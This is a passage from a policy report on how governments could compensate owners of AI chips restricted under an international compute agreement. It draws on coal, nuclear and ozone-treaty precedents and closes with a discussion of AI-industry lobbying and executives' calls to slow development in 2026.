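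Germany then submitted a much more cautious calculation, which counted RWE's lost profits only until the end of 2026 and for no more than three years after a unit closed. But electricity prices had risen almost eightfold between 2020 and 2022, so even over this short period the losses had a present value of €2.2 billion, compared with a present value of €1.7 billion for the payments. The Commission approved the aid in December 2023. The promised sum had stayed at €2.6 billion while the reasoning behind it changed, so the sum is a poor measure of what RWE lost.

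RWE received no compensation until the European Commission approved it, three years after Germany had notified the Commission. By then RWE had shut five power units and a briquette operation, according to its *European Commission approves compensation for early phase out of coal* (2023). A large utility could wait that long, but three years is the remaining life of the model campus's chips. An EU country that paid chip owners more than the law required would probably need the same approval, so it would have to apply before ordering any shutdown.

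LEAG's agreement may be a better model. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that Germany first pays for fixed extra costs, such as support for workers. It calculates lost profits only when each plant closes, using an approved formula, and the total cannot exceed €1.75 billion. A similar formula for chips could use rental prices on the day of surrender, though lenders would not know in advance how much the owner would receive.

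### Auctions for German hard coal

Germany used reverse auctions to close plants that burn hard coal, which they can import. In a reverse auction, sellers compete by offering to accept less. Each owner named a price per megawatt to stop burning coal, and the government accepted bids until it had the capacity it wanted. Winners received the price they had bid, up to a legal cap. INET Oxford's *Coal phase out auctions are a transparent and cost-effective way* describes Germany as the only country to have closed coal plants this way.

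*The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (2024) explains the attraction of auctions. Owners know their closure costs better than the government does, and in a negotiation they have reason to exaggerate them. In an auction, an owner who asks for too much may lose and later have to close without payment. This discourages exaggeration only if owners offer more capacity than the government wants to buy.

| Results announced | Capacity sought | Capacity accepted | Winning bids per megawatt |
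|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €6,047 to €150,000, average €66,259 |
| April 2021 | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | €0 to €59,000 |
| July 2021 | 2,481 MW | 2,133 MW | €0 to €155,000, average €102,799 |
| August 2023 (final round) | 542 MW | About 280 MW | €45,000 to €85,200 |

In the first round of Germany's coal phase-out tenders, the cap on bids was €165,000, according to *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) by Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator. Its *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) gives a cap of €155,000 and attributes the low bids to competition. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that owners offered too little capacity and every bid won, including some at €155,000. The average price was 55 percent higher than in the first round,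 though electricity prices were also rising, which made closure more costly for owners.

Owners who did not bid risked closure without payment. In the last round, bids fell about 262 megawatts short of the target. The regulator covered the gap by banning coal at the oldest plant on its list, a 780-megawatt unit owned by the utility EnBW, with 30 months' notice and no compensation (Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023)). Over seven rounds, 41 facilities totaling about 10,700 megawatts won payments, and three others totaling 1,400 megawatts received bans.

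The auctions had cost about €700 million by early 2023, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). Per megawatt, RWE's negotiated payment was three to four times the known auction averages. That comparison overstates the auctions' advantage, because lignite plants are cheaper to run and would probably have earned more by staying open.

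Germany may also have paid for closures that would have happened anyway. Some owners bid zero, which suggests they expected little from staying open. By 2025 so many coal plants had left the market that the regulator needed no bans to meet its 2028 target (Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phase-out* (2025)). A chip auction would attract similar sellers, such as owners about to scrap old hardware.

*How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, criticizes how Germany chose the winning bids. The regulator ranked bids by price relative to each plant's past carbon emissions per megawatt, so some efficient modern plants closed before older ones. Frontier Economics adds that low caps and short deadlines put owners off once power prices soared. During the energy crisis, Germany let some plants that were due to close return to the market. A government could reverse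 a chip policy in this way if it had stored the chips under seal, but not if it had crushed them.

### Ten years of dispute over nuclear plants

In 2010, Germany extended the operating lives of its nuclear reactors. Months later, after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it closed eight of them and ordered the rest to shut by 2022. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the exit in December 2016. It ruled that the exit was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. But it held that two companies, RWE and the Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall, deserved a remedy for electricity quotas that they had received under a 2002 law and could no longer use. Companies that had invested because of the 2010 extension also had a claim.

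Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018 that was expected to cost up to €1 billion, but the court rejected it as inadequate in 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. Vattenfall was also pursuing a claim against Germany in international arbitration. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.43 billion, including €1.425 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law* reports that about €2.3 billion of this was for unusable quotas. World Nuclear News gives the rate as €33.22 per megawatt-hour. In return, the companies dropped all their legal actions, including Vattenfall's arbitration, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

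A dispute that long would work badly for chips. Suppose the owner of the model campus won $2.3 billion for its chips after ten years. Without interest, the award would have a present value of about $0.9 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. With interest at 10 percent, taxpayers would owe $6.0 billion, far more than the $3.6 billion the campus could have earned from its customer contract before the chips wore out.

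Similar quotas could also expose governments that license computing to compensation claims. If a license promised a monitored facility a stated amount of computation and the government later reduced that amount, the owner might claim payment for the unused part. A fixed rate per unit, like the one in the nuclear settlement, would at least make the claim easy to calculate.

### Yearly payments in Alberta

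In November 2016 Alberta agreed to pay three companies to stop burning coal at six units by the end of 2030. The province's other 12 units were due to close or switch to gas before then, according to *Alberta inks $1.36bn deal with three firms to shut down coal plants*. The companies share C$97 million a year for 14 years. Capkun (2016), in *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta*, reports that a carbon price on industry funds the payments.

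According to the law blog ABlawg (2016), the six units were expected to close between 2036 and 2061, and the province based each company's payment on these dates. Capital Power receives the largest share, C$52.4 million a year. In return, the company agreed to stay in Alberta's electricity market and support the communities around its plants through 2030, Lock reports in *Capital Power reaches agreement with the Government of Alberta*.

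Owners could keep their plants and convert them to gas. Capital Power's chief executive said the settlement took that possibility into account (Mining Weekly's *Alberta to pay coal power producers C$1.1bn to transition away from coal*). Chips barred from training could still be useful for inference, so a scheme could likewise pay only for the value the restriction removed.

Alberta's last coal unit switched to gas in June 2024, more than six years early. The payments may have helped, but cheap gas and the carbon price also gave owners reasons to switch.

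Yearly payments would let the government punish cheating in a chip scheme. Chips are easier to hide than a coal plant, so an owner might hand over most of them and conceal the rest. The government could stop paying if inspectors found the hidden chips. But fourteen years is too long, because the $2.4 billion for the model campus's chips would come to only $171 million a year, and the owner owes its lender $780 million in the next year alone. The government could instead pay the lender's $1.8 billion at once and release the remaining $0.6 billion in instalments over three years, each after a clean inspection.

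### A Dutch ban with notice instead of payment

A Dutch law of December 2019 bans coal in power stations by 2030. Two German companies, RWE and Uniper, had opened Dutch coal plants in 2015 and 2016 and expected them to run for about 40 years. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), RWE sought €1.4 billion in compensation and Uniper €1 billion. The companies argued that the Dutch government had invited them to build the plants. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted payment for bad investments (BNN Bloomberg, 2022).

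In November 2022 a court in The Hague rejected RWE's and Uniper's claims for compensation. It held that the ban interfered with the companies' property but was lawful and proportionate. The companies could have foreseen that a ban would follow unless emissions fell very sharply before 2020, according to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*.

RWE and Uniper had also started treaty arbitration in 2021, seeking €2.4 billion in total. According to the campaign group SOMO, German courts declared those cases inadmissible because of earlier rulings by the EU's highest court. Uniper had to drop its case as a condition of a bailout (GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022)), and RWE later withdrew its own.

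The Dutch owners had ten years' notice, a quarter of a plant's expected 40-year life. The equivalent for a chip with a five-year life is 15 months, but the MIRI draft gives 120 days, less than 7 percent of that life. Germany's unpaid bans give a similarly short notice of 30 months, about 6 percent of a plant's life, but they apply to its oldest plants, which have had decades to earn back their cost. The MIRI draft would also cover chips that a company installed the week before.

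Chip owners could also say that they had less warning than the Dutch companies, because no government has yet committed to limiting AI computation. And the Dutch government could be sure that the plants would still be there in 2030, whereas owners might move their chips out of the country during a long notice period.

### Bonds repaid through electricity bills

Regulated utilities can pass losses on to their customers, but this became harder in the 1990s, when many US states ended local monopolies and let customers choose their supplier. Some utilities were left with nuclear plants and long-term power contracts whose full costs they could not recover at market prices. Analysts estimated these stranded costs at more than $100 billion nationwide.

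Utilities argued that regulators had approved the spending and should let them recover it. Opponents replied that shareholders had already earned returns for taking the risk of such losses. Many states let utilities collect much of the money through a charge on everyone who used the local power lines, including customers who had switched to another supplier.

Utilities got the money sooner through securitization, which turns future payments into bonds. A state law gives the utility the right to collect the charge. The utility sells this right to a separate company, which issues bonds and passes the proceeds to the utility. Customers repay the bonds through their bills, and the regulator adjusts the charge regularly so that it covers the payments. California's three largest private utilities raised about $6 billion this way in 1997.

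Because customers cannot easily avoid the charge, investors accept a low interest rate. Repaying $1 billion over ten years costs about $130 million a year at 5 percent interest, but $163 million at 10 percent.

A cloud company could not copy this on its own, because its customers could move to a competitor if it added a charge for chips it had lost. But a government could impose a levy on all computing in monitored facilities, where every large lawful cluster would have to be. If bonds at 5 percent covered the middle estimate of the worldwide loss, $280 billion, repaying them over ten years would take about $36 billion a year. Spread over 20 million H100-equivalents running all the time, that is about 21 cents an hour for each, or 7 percent of the hourly H100 rent of $2.82 quoted earlier.

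The levy would have to cover hyperscalers' own use of their chips, which produces no customer bill. Investors would also need confidence that the levy would last ten years. Consolidation might end sooner, so the law would have to keep the levy in force until the bonds were repaid.

### A reverse auction for chips

Under the existing proposals, most owners would keep their chips, but some might rather sell them than pay to move them. Suppose a chip would earn $15,000 over the rest of its life at a new site but would cost $4,000 to move and host. The owner should accept any payment above $11,000. The government does not know these figures, but an auction could give owners a reason to reveal them.

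Owners would bid a price per H100-equivalent of working capacity, which inspectors would test on delivery. Bidding per chip would reward owners for handing in their weakest hardware. In this example, the government wants 100,000 H100-equivalents and caps bids at $24,000:

| Owner | Capacity offered | Bid per H100-equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | $9,000 | Accepted |
| B | 30,000 | $12,000 | Accepted |
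| C | 50,000 | $16,000 | Accepted |
| D | 30,000 | $20,000 | Rejected |
| E | 20,000 | $24,000 | Rejected |

If each winner receives its own bid, the government pays $1.34 billion. But if D and E agree to stay out, A, B and C know that the government needs everything they offer, so they all bid the cap and collect $2.4 billion. They could share the extra $1.06 billion with D and E.

If owners colluded in this way, bids would cluster near the cap even for chips of different ages, total offers would barely match the amount sought, and the same owners might take turns staying out. Germany's third coal round had too few offers and some bids at the cap, but this does not prove collusion, because an owner who expects little competition can bid the cap without talking to anyone. Investigators would also need the losing bids, and German law did not provide for publishing them.

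The government could make collusion harder by promising to reject the most expensive fifth of the capacity offered. If only A, B and C took part, the government would buy 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the three would have to agree on whose offers would be rejected. Even so, an auction would work poorly for the largest owners, since five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Germany's lignite industry was even more concentrated, and the government chose to negotiate. A government could negotiate with the hyperscalers and hold auctions for smaller owners.

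A falling cap encourages owners to sell early, but for chips it would have to fall quickly. The model campus earns about $1,000 per chip each month, so an owner who expected to receive the cap would gain by waiting unless the cap fell by more than $1,000 a month. Germany's cap fell by only 6 percent between the first two rounds. If rents rose sharply, a fast-falling cap would deter bidders, as Frontier Economics says happened with coal. The government could therefore link the cap to a rental index.

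The MIRI draft's 120-day deadline leaves little time for auctions. Bids for Germany's second round were due on 4 January 2021, and the regulator announced the results 87 days later. The third round took 75 days. At that pace, there would be time for only one round of a chip auction, and losing bidders would have about a month to move their hardware. Standard chips should be easier to compare than power plants, but inspectors would still have to test them and check who owned them.

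The deadline also changes what owners bid. If the receiving sites were full, an unsold chip would stand idle, and its owner might accept almost any price. If owners doubted that the government could enforce the deadline, they would hold out for the price cap. Holding the auction before the 120 days began would avoid much of this pressure. If that were impossible, inspectors could seal the chips in place while the bidding continued.

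## Sharing the cost among countries

The governments that closed power plants paid their own companies. An AI agreement would restrict chips in many countries at once, and some governments might refuse to join unless others helped pay. The closest precedent for such help is the Multilateral Fund, which since 1991 has paid developing countries to phase out the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls.

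### How the Multilateral Fund works

Developed countries pay into the fund roughly in proportion to their shares of the United Nations budget, which depend mainly on national income. No country pays more than 22 percent, which is the United States' share. The money goes to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person a year, according to a notice republished by Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group. China qualifies as a recipient, so it owes nothing, although its share of the UN budget is now almost as large as that of the United States.

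An Executive Committee of seven donor and seven recipient countries decides which projects to fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither group can control the fund alone. Four international agencies, including the World Bank, carry out most of the projects.

Governments set the fund's budget every three years. Budgets before 2024 averaged about $500 million, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). At that average, the eleven budgets from 1991 to 2023 total about $5.5 billion. New contributions were lower, at about $4.7 billion, because budgets include unspent money from earlier periods. Both totals are less than the $6.0 billion cost of building the model campus.

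The budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda*). The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments agreed on $695 million in November 2026, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over.

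The Secretariat calls this support adequate, but many delegates thought it fell short of real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). A year earlier, the United States had repeatedly called the previous budget too high and predicted that the committee would approve little more than half of it, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* by EIA, an environmental campaign group. The $335 million carried over, about a third of the previous budget, is some evidence for that complaint, though slow spending can also mean that projects take a long time to prepare.

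### Calculating incremental cost

The fund pays incremental cost, which is the extra cost of complying with the treaty minus any savings. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes the costs of converting a factory, retraining its workers and buying patents. It also includes the cost of retiring a plant early or forcing it to stand idle, if no new capacity replaces it. Officials must check that no cost is counted twice and consider whether the old plant has another use.

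For chips, the calculation might look like this. Suppose a company has to move 10,000 chips, of the same age and type as the model campus's, to a monitored facility for their last three years:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Moving the chips, at 5% of their $240 million book value | $12 million |
| Hosting fees for 15 megawatts, at $28 million a year | $84 million |
| Savings on staff and security at the old site, at $4 million a year | −$12 million |
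| Rent from a new tenant in the old hall, at $10 million a year | −$30 million |
| **Incremental cost** | **$54 million** |

The table leaves out any income the company loses because its chips may no longer be used to train large models. According to UNEP, the Montreal rules for HFCs allow the fund to pay chemical producers for lost profit when they close or cut production, for dismantling plants, and for compensating displaced workers. A chip fund with the same rule would cover much larger losses than one that paid only for the move.

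Companies that use HFCs to make other products can instead normally receive up to a fixed amount for each kilogram they stop using, such as $13.76 for household refrigerator manufacturers and $9.00 for foam manufacturers. Small companies can receive 32 to 40 percent more. Countries that use very little get a fixed grant of $135,000 to $360,000 for their first HFC reduction target and must promise to meet it without asking for more. A chip fund could likewise give fixed grants to countries with only a few clusters.

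### Paying Chinese factories to close

The fund's largest closure agreement is with China, which made most of the developing world's HCFCs. In 2013 the Executive Committee agreed in principle to pay up to $385 million for China to end HCFC production by 2030, except for HCFCs used as raw materials for other chemicals. The first stage was worth $95 million. China also promised to retire its factories' unused capacity, which prevented them from restarting idle lines to replace the ones they closed.

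The committee pays in instalments and requires proof of progress. Under the China agreement, verifiers working for the World Bank check factories' output against records such as stocks and sales. In December 2024, the committee considered the verification report for 2023 and approved the third instalment of the plan's second stage, according to UNEP. The United States was on the committee that year and China was not. A chip fund could likewise have inspectors match serial numbers to chips and confirm that the old site was empty before it released an instalment.

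Such checks can miss violations, as an earlier agreement shows. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its factories for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer more than HCFCs do. Reported production of one CFC, CFC-11, had fallen to almost nothing by 2010. But in 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012 than before. A later study traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. EIA's investigators found Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, partly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

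Emissions fell sharply after the discovery, and China said it had punished illegal producers. The fund had paid known factories to close, but that did not stop others from making the chemical in secret. A chip fund would have the same weakness if it paid owners for the clusters they declared and had no way to find undeclared ones. It also could not rely on atmospheric measurements, which exposed the CFC-11 emissions, because idle or hidden chips leave no trace in the atmosphere. Satellite images and electricity records might reveal a large site, but a small cluster could escape notice. Discovering the CFC-11 emissions took about six years, longer than the five-year life assumed here for a chip.

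The exception for raw materials also lets factories keep making HCFC-22 for use in plastics, which produces HFC-23 as waste. The Ozone Secretariat reports a continuing gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries declare and the amounts observed in the atmosphere. In November 2026, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, partly because of disputes over data and legal liability. Like HCFC-22, chips have both permitted and forbidden uses, so inspectors would need to know what each cluster was doing as well as where it was. Host countries might object to sharing that information.

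### A $100 billion fund under three keys

The Multilateral Fund moves money from rich countries to poorer ones. A fund for chip owners could do the opposite, because most AI chips are in the United States. The example below uses the shares given earlier, with about 75 percent of chips in the United States and 15 percent in China.

Suppose a fund pays $100 billion to chip owners, in proportion to the computing capacity in each country. Governments could divide the cost using one of three contribution keys:

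- *UN scale*: each country pays its share of the UN budget, currently 22 percent for the United States and about 20 percent for China.
- *Chips held*: each country pays according to its share of the world's computing capacity.
- *Benefit*: each country pays according to how much it gains from lower risk. If every person gains equally, the key is its share of world population, about 4.2 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China.

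The example includes two invented countries. One is a Gulf state that has 10 million people and 1 percent of the chips, and pays 0.6 percent of the UN budget. The other is a poorer state that has 50 million people and 0.01 percent of the chips, and pays 0.05 percent of the UN budget. The last three columns show what owners in each country receive minus what its government pays.

| Country | Owners receive | Net, UN scale | Net, chips held | Net, benefit |
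|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $75bn | +$53bn | $0 | +$70.8bn |
| China | $15bn | −$5bn | $0 | −$2bn |
| Gulf state | $1bn | +$0.4bn | $0 | +$0.9bn |
| State with few chips | $0.01bn | −$0.04bn | $0 | −$0.6bn |
| All others | $9bn | −$48.4bn | $0 | −$69.1bn |

Under the UN scale, the rest of the world would send $53 billion to chip owners in the United States. Under the benefit key, it would send more, and the poorer state would pay about 12 times as much as under the UN scale. If benefit depended on income instead of population, the United States would pay about 26 percent of the cost, and its chip owners would still receive $49 billion more than it paid. Charging countries by the chips they hold would move no money between them, because each government would pay exactly what its own chip owners receive.

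These figures depend on counting chips by location. China's net payment under the UN scale would rise from $5 billion to about $15 billion if the fund counted chips by the owner's nationality, because Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the Gulf state's $1 billion would probably go to US companies with data centers there. The fund would have to pay those companies directly or trust the host government to pass the money on.

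Each key reflects a different view of who should pay. The UN scale is based on ability to pay. Charging by chips held treats the chips as a source of danger, much as a pollution tax treats emissions. The benefit key treats them as lawful property whose owners make a sacrifice for everyone, which is the argument US owners would make in court under *Armstrong*. In protecting the ozone layer, both ability to pay and responsibility put the cost on rich countries, because they had used most of the chemicals and could best afford to replace them. With chips, however, most of the compensation claims are in the richest country.

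An American official could argue that other countries should contribute because the restrictions would protect their citizens too. A taxpayer in a poorer country could answer that US companies expected to keep the profits from AI, so those companies or the US government should bear the loss. The second argument would probably prevail. Donors have just agreed to give the ozone fund less than $700 million, and a $100 billion fund would be about 100 times the ozone fund's largest budget.

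Voting rules would also be a problem. Under the UN scale, the United States would be both the largest contributor and the largest recipient. The Montreal committee balances donors, who want to limit spending, against recipients, who want higher payments. A US member of the chip fund's committee would have both interests and could approve generous payments to US companies, funded mostly by other countries.

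A narrower fund would follow the Montreal model more closely. China and each rich country would compensate owners on their own territory, and the common fund would pay the incremental costs of poorer states. If those states accounted for 2 percent of the $100 billion in claims, the fund would need $2 billion. That is still twice the record Montreal budget, but the money would go to states that might otherwise be unable to pay. The Gulf state would receive nothing, because it could afford to compensate its own owners.

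### Paying with computing capacity

Countries that own few chips also give up the chance to build large data centers later, a loss that a fund paying only for existing equipment would not cover. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar concern by giving developing countries extra years to comply. AI proposals instead offer benefits in kind. Plan A gives countries that join a share of computing capacity, and the MIRI draft offers members access to infrastructure. The Executive Council's contributions under the draft cover the coalition's budget but not these benefits.

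At the H100 rent of $2.82 an hour quoted earlier, the use of 10,000 H100-equivalents is worth about $247 million a year. If limits on training pushed rents down by 19 to 34 percent, that value would fall to between $163 million and $200 million. Even $163 million is more than three times the $50 million that the poorer state would pay into the $100 billion fund under the UN scale.

A compute share has some advantages over cash. Inspectors could check how the recipient used it, and the members could withdraw it if the country broke the agreement. The threat of withdrawal is a serious drawback for the recipient, because a dispute with the United States or China could cut off hospitals or government offices that depend on the service. A data center on the country's own territory would give it more security, but inspectors would have another site to check, and chips could disappear from it.

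A poor country might also lack the engineers, data or electricity to use its share well. Letting it rent out unused capacity would partly solve this by providing income. The Montreal fund addresses a similar problem by paying for training and patents as well as equipment, and a chip agreement could include technical help and licenses to use AI models.

If governments promised 1 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents to countries that joined, the capacity would be worth about $4.9 billion a year at current rents. Governments could rent this capacity from private owners, which would put the cost on taxpayers, or require owners to supply it free, which would increase the losses the scheme was meant to compensate. Capacity that became hard to rent after a training ban would cost less to provide.

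### States that hold out for more

A country may ask for more than its costs if its refusal would weaken the agreement. Suppose joining would cost the Gulf state $1 billion. If it stayed out, companies could move chips there, and the members would have to spend $6 billion on extra security and monitoring. Any payment between $1 billion and $6 billion would leave both sides better off, so the Gulf state has reason to ask for nearly $6 billion. If five similar states each received that much, the members would pay nearly $30 billion to cover $5 billion of costs.

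Countries have won money by holding out before. India and China refused to join the Montreal Protocol until rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the fund, and then China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. They had a fair case, because replacing the chemicals would have been expensive and they had done little to cause the ozone damage. The incremental-cost rule helps separate fair claims from bargaining, because it ties payment to documented costs rather than to the trouble a country could cause.

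The rule works best for small and medium-sized countries. According to UNEP, the Montreal committee uses set rates for refrigerant servicing in most recipient countries but considers the very largest users case by case. A chip agreement would probably have to consider countries with unusual costs individually too. It could discourage other countries from delaying by promising that none would get better terms for joining later.

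Members can also make staying out less attractive. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the MIRI draft would normally deny AI chips to non-members. On the schedule used here, the Gulf state's existing chips would lose all their value within five years, so its bargaining power would shrink each year as long as members controlled the supply of new chips. The first year would be the most dangerous, because the state would still have modern hardware and companies elsewhere would be looking for somewhere to move their own chips.

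The agreement could not work without both the United States and China, so trade limits and a payment formula would do little to restrain either of them. Each could demand terms that no smaller country would get. Both might care less about money than about how many chips the other was allowed to keep, which a common fund could do little to settle.

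## Using payments to reduce opposition

Before a government can join an agreement on AI chips, it has to overcome resistance from the companies the agreement would restrict. Compensation could weaken that resistance, but how much depends on what the companies think they would lose.

### How losses turn into resistance

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose can defeat a much larger one. Each member of the small group has enough at stake to help pay for a campaign, while members of the large group each gain so little that most leave the work to others.

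Suppose a consolidation rule would cost chip owners $50 billion and offer no compensation. Together, they would gain by spending up to $500 million to make the rule one percentage point less likely:

**$50 billion × 1% = $500 million**

Suppose the same rule is worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, or $330 billion in total. Raising its chance of adoption by one percentage point is then worth $10 to each citizen, which is hardly enough to justify an afternoon of campaigning.

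Compensation reduces how much owners stand to lose, and so how much it makes sense for them to spend on opposing the mandate. If the government promised to cover 80 percent of a $50 billion loss, owners would still lose $10 billion, which would justify spending only $100 million for each percentage point by which they lowered the mandate's chance of passing.

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. When either group expects to lose most of what it has, it fights for survival and becomes less willing to bargain. By this reasoning, a neocloud that has little except chips and debt would resist consolidation more fiercely than a hyperscaler that lost the same amount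 but had other businesses.

### Lobbying and election spending in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have spent far less than $500 million on US politics, though no government has yet committed to a rule like this. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports a record of almost $130 million in AI-related federal lobbying in 2025. The table's figures for individual companies cover lobbying on all subjects.

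| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related federal lobbying, all clients | 2025 | Almost $130m |
| Alphabet, federal lobbying | 2025 | $16.6m |
| Microsoft, federal lobbying | 2025 | $10.1m |
| Meta, federal lobbying | July–September 2026 | $5.9m |
| Anthropic, federal lobbying | January–September 2026 | $5.7m |
| OpenAI, federal lobbying | January–September 2026 | $3.7m |
| AI super PACs, races for Congress | 2026 elections | $79m |
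| Meta, planned spending on state elections | 2026 | $65m |

The Alphabet and Microsoft figures come from Raw Story, and Meta's lobbying figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are sums of quarterly figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

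*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent nearly 60 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It puts their combined spending that quarter at about $7.5 million. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

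Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. The AI industry has two rival super PAC networks, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Meta's separate $65 million goes to state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

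The $130 million of lobbying, the $79 million from super PACs and Meta's $65 million add up to $274 million. If owners stood to lose $280 billion worldwide, the middle estimate, that spending would pay for itself by making the rule a tenth of a percentage point less likely. So the industry could afford a much larger campaign against consolidation.

It is less clear whether the money would work. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. He lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found shortly before the November elections that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. The industry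 then lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Olson's argument is strongest when the public has little interest in an issue, so it applies less well to AI in 2026, when public interest was high.

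### Which companies would resist

Opposition would not be uniform, because some companies could gain from parts of the regime.

| Type of company | Main reason to resist | What might win it over |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Less training work and slower growth | Income from hosting other owners' chips |
| Neocloud | Bankruptcy | Fast payment that covers its debts |
| Leading AI developer | Lost profits from future models | A rule that binds its rivals equally |
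| Trailing AI developer | Less chance of catching up | Lower spending on training |
| Chip maker | Fewer sales of new chips | Orders for chips with built-in monitoring |
| Lender | Missed repayments | Repayment from the compensation |
| Owner of a small cluster | Moving costs and hosting fees | A simple payment from a price list |

Several large companies fit more than one row. Google, for example, designs chips, develops models and owns sites that could host other companies' hardware. Its position might depend on whether it expected the hosting fees to outweigh the loss of future models.

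### Company leaders who want to slow down

Some AI executives have asked for limits. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier". According to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards, and limits on how fast unchecked progress can go. He also hopes for agreements with rival governments, the hardest of which would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

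OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. He later said that pacing did not mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also expressed support.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that each company has enough reason to build safely without a joint agreement because customers will avoid AI they cannot trust and courts can hold companies liable for harm. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He had earlier warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could help foreign competitors (Business Today, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t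 need to slow down*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also saw little need for new regulation or a slowdown (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger argues that a joint slowdown would benefit every AI company, including those that asked for one. No company can slow down alone without falling behind, but if all slowed down together, they could spend less while their customers learned to use existing models.

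Sky News Arabia's *خسائر فادحة تحاصر* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. If a slowdown cut those costs by a quarter without reducing revenue, the loss would fall to about $5.7 billion. Revenue might also fall, however, if customers were paying partly for regular improvements.

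Critics see self-interest in calls for a slowdown. The investor Michael Burry said a slowdown would protect established companies from competitors that are catching up, and the former White House adviser David Sacks accused them of seeking favorable regulation (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to go public.

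Even if the executives were acting out of self-interest, their support could still be useful to a government seeking an agreement. But they endorsed something much milder than the MIRI draft. A company can favor slower progress toward better models and still oppose a treaty that stops it from training them at all.

### Why paying for chips may not be enough

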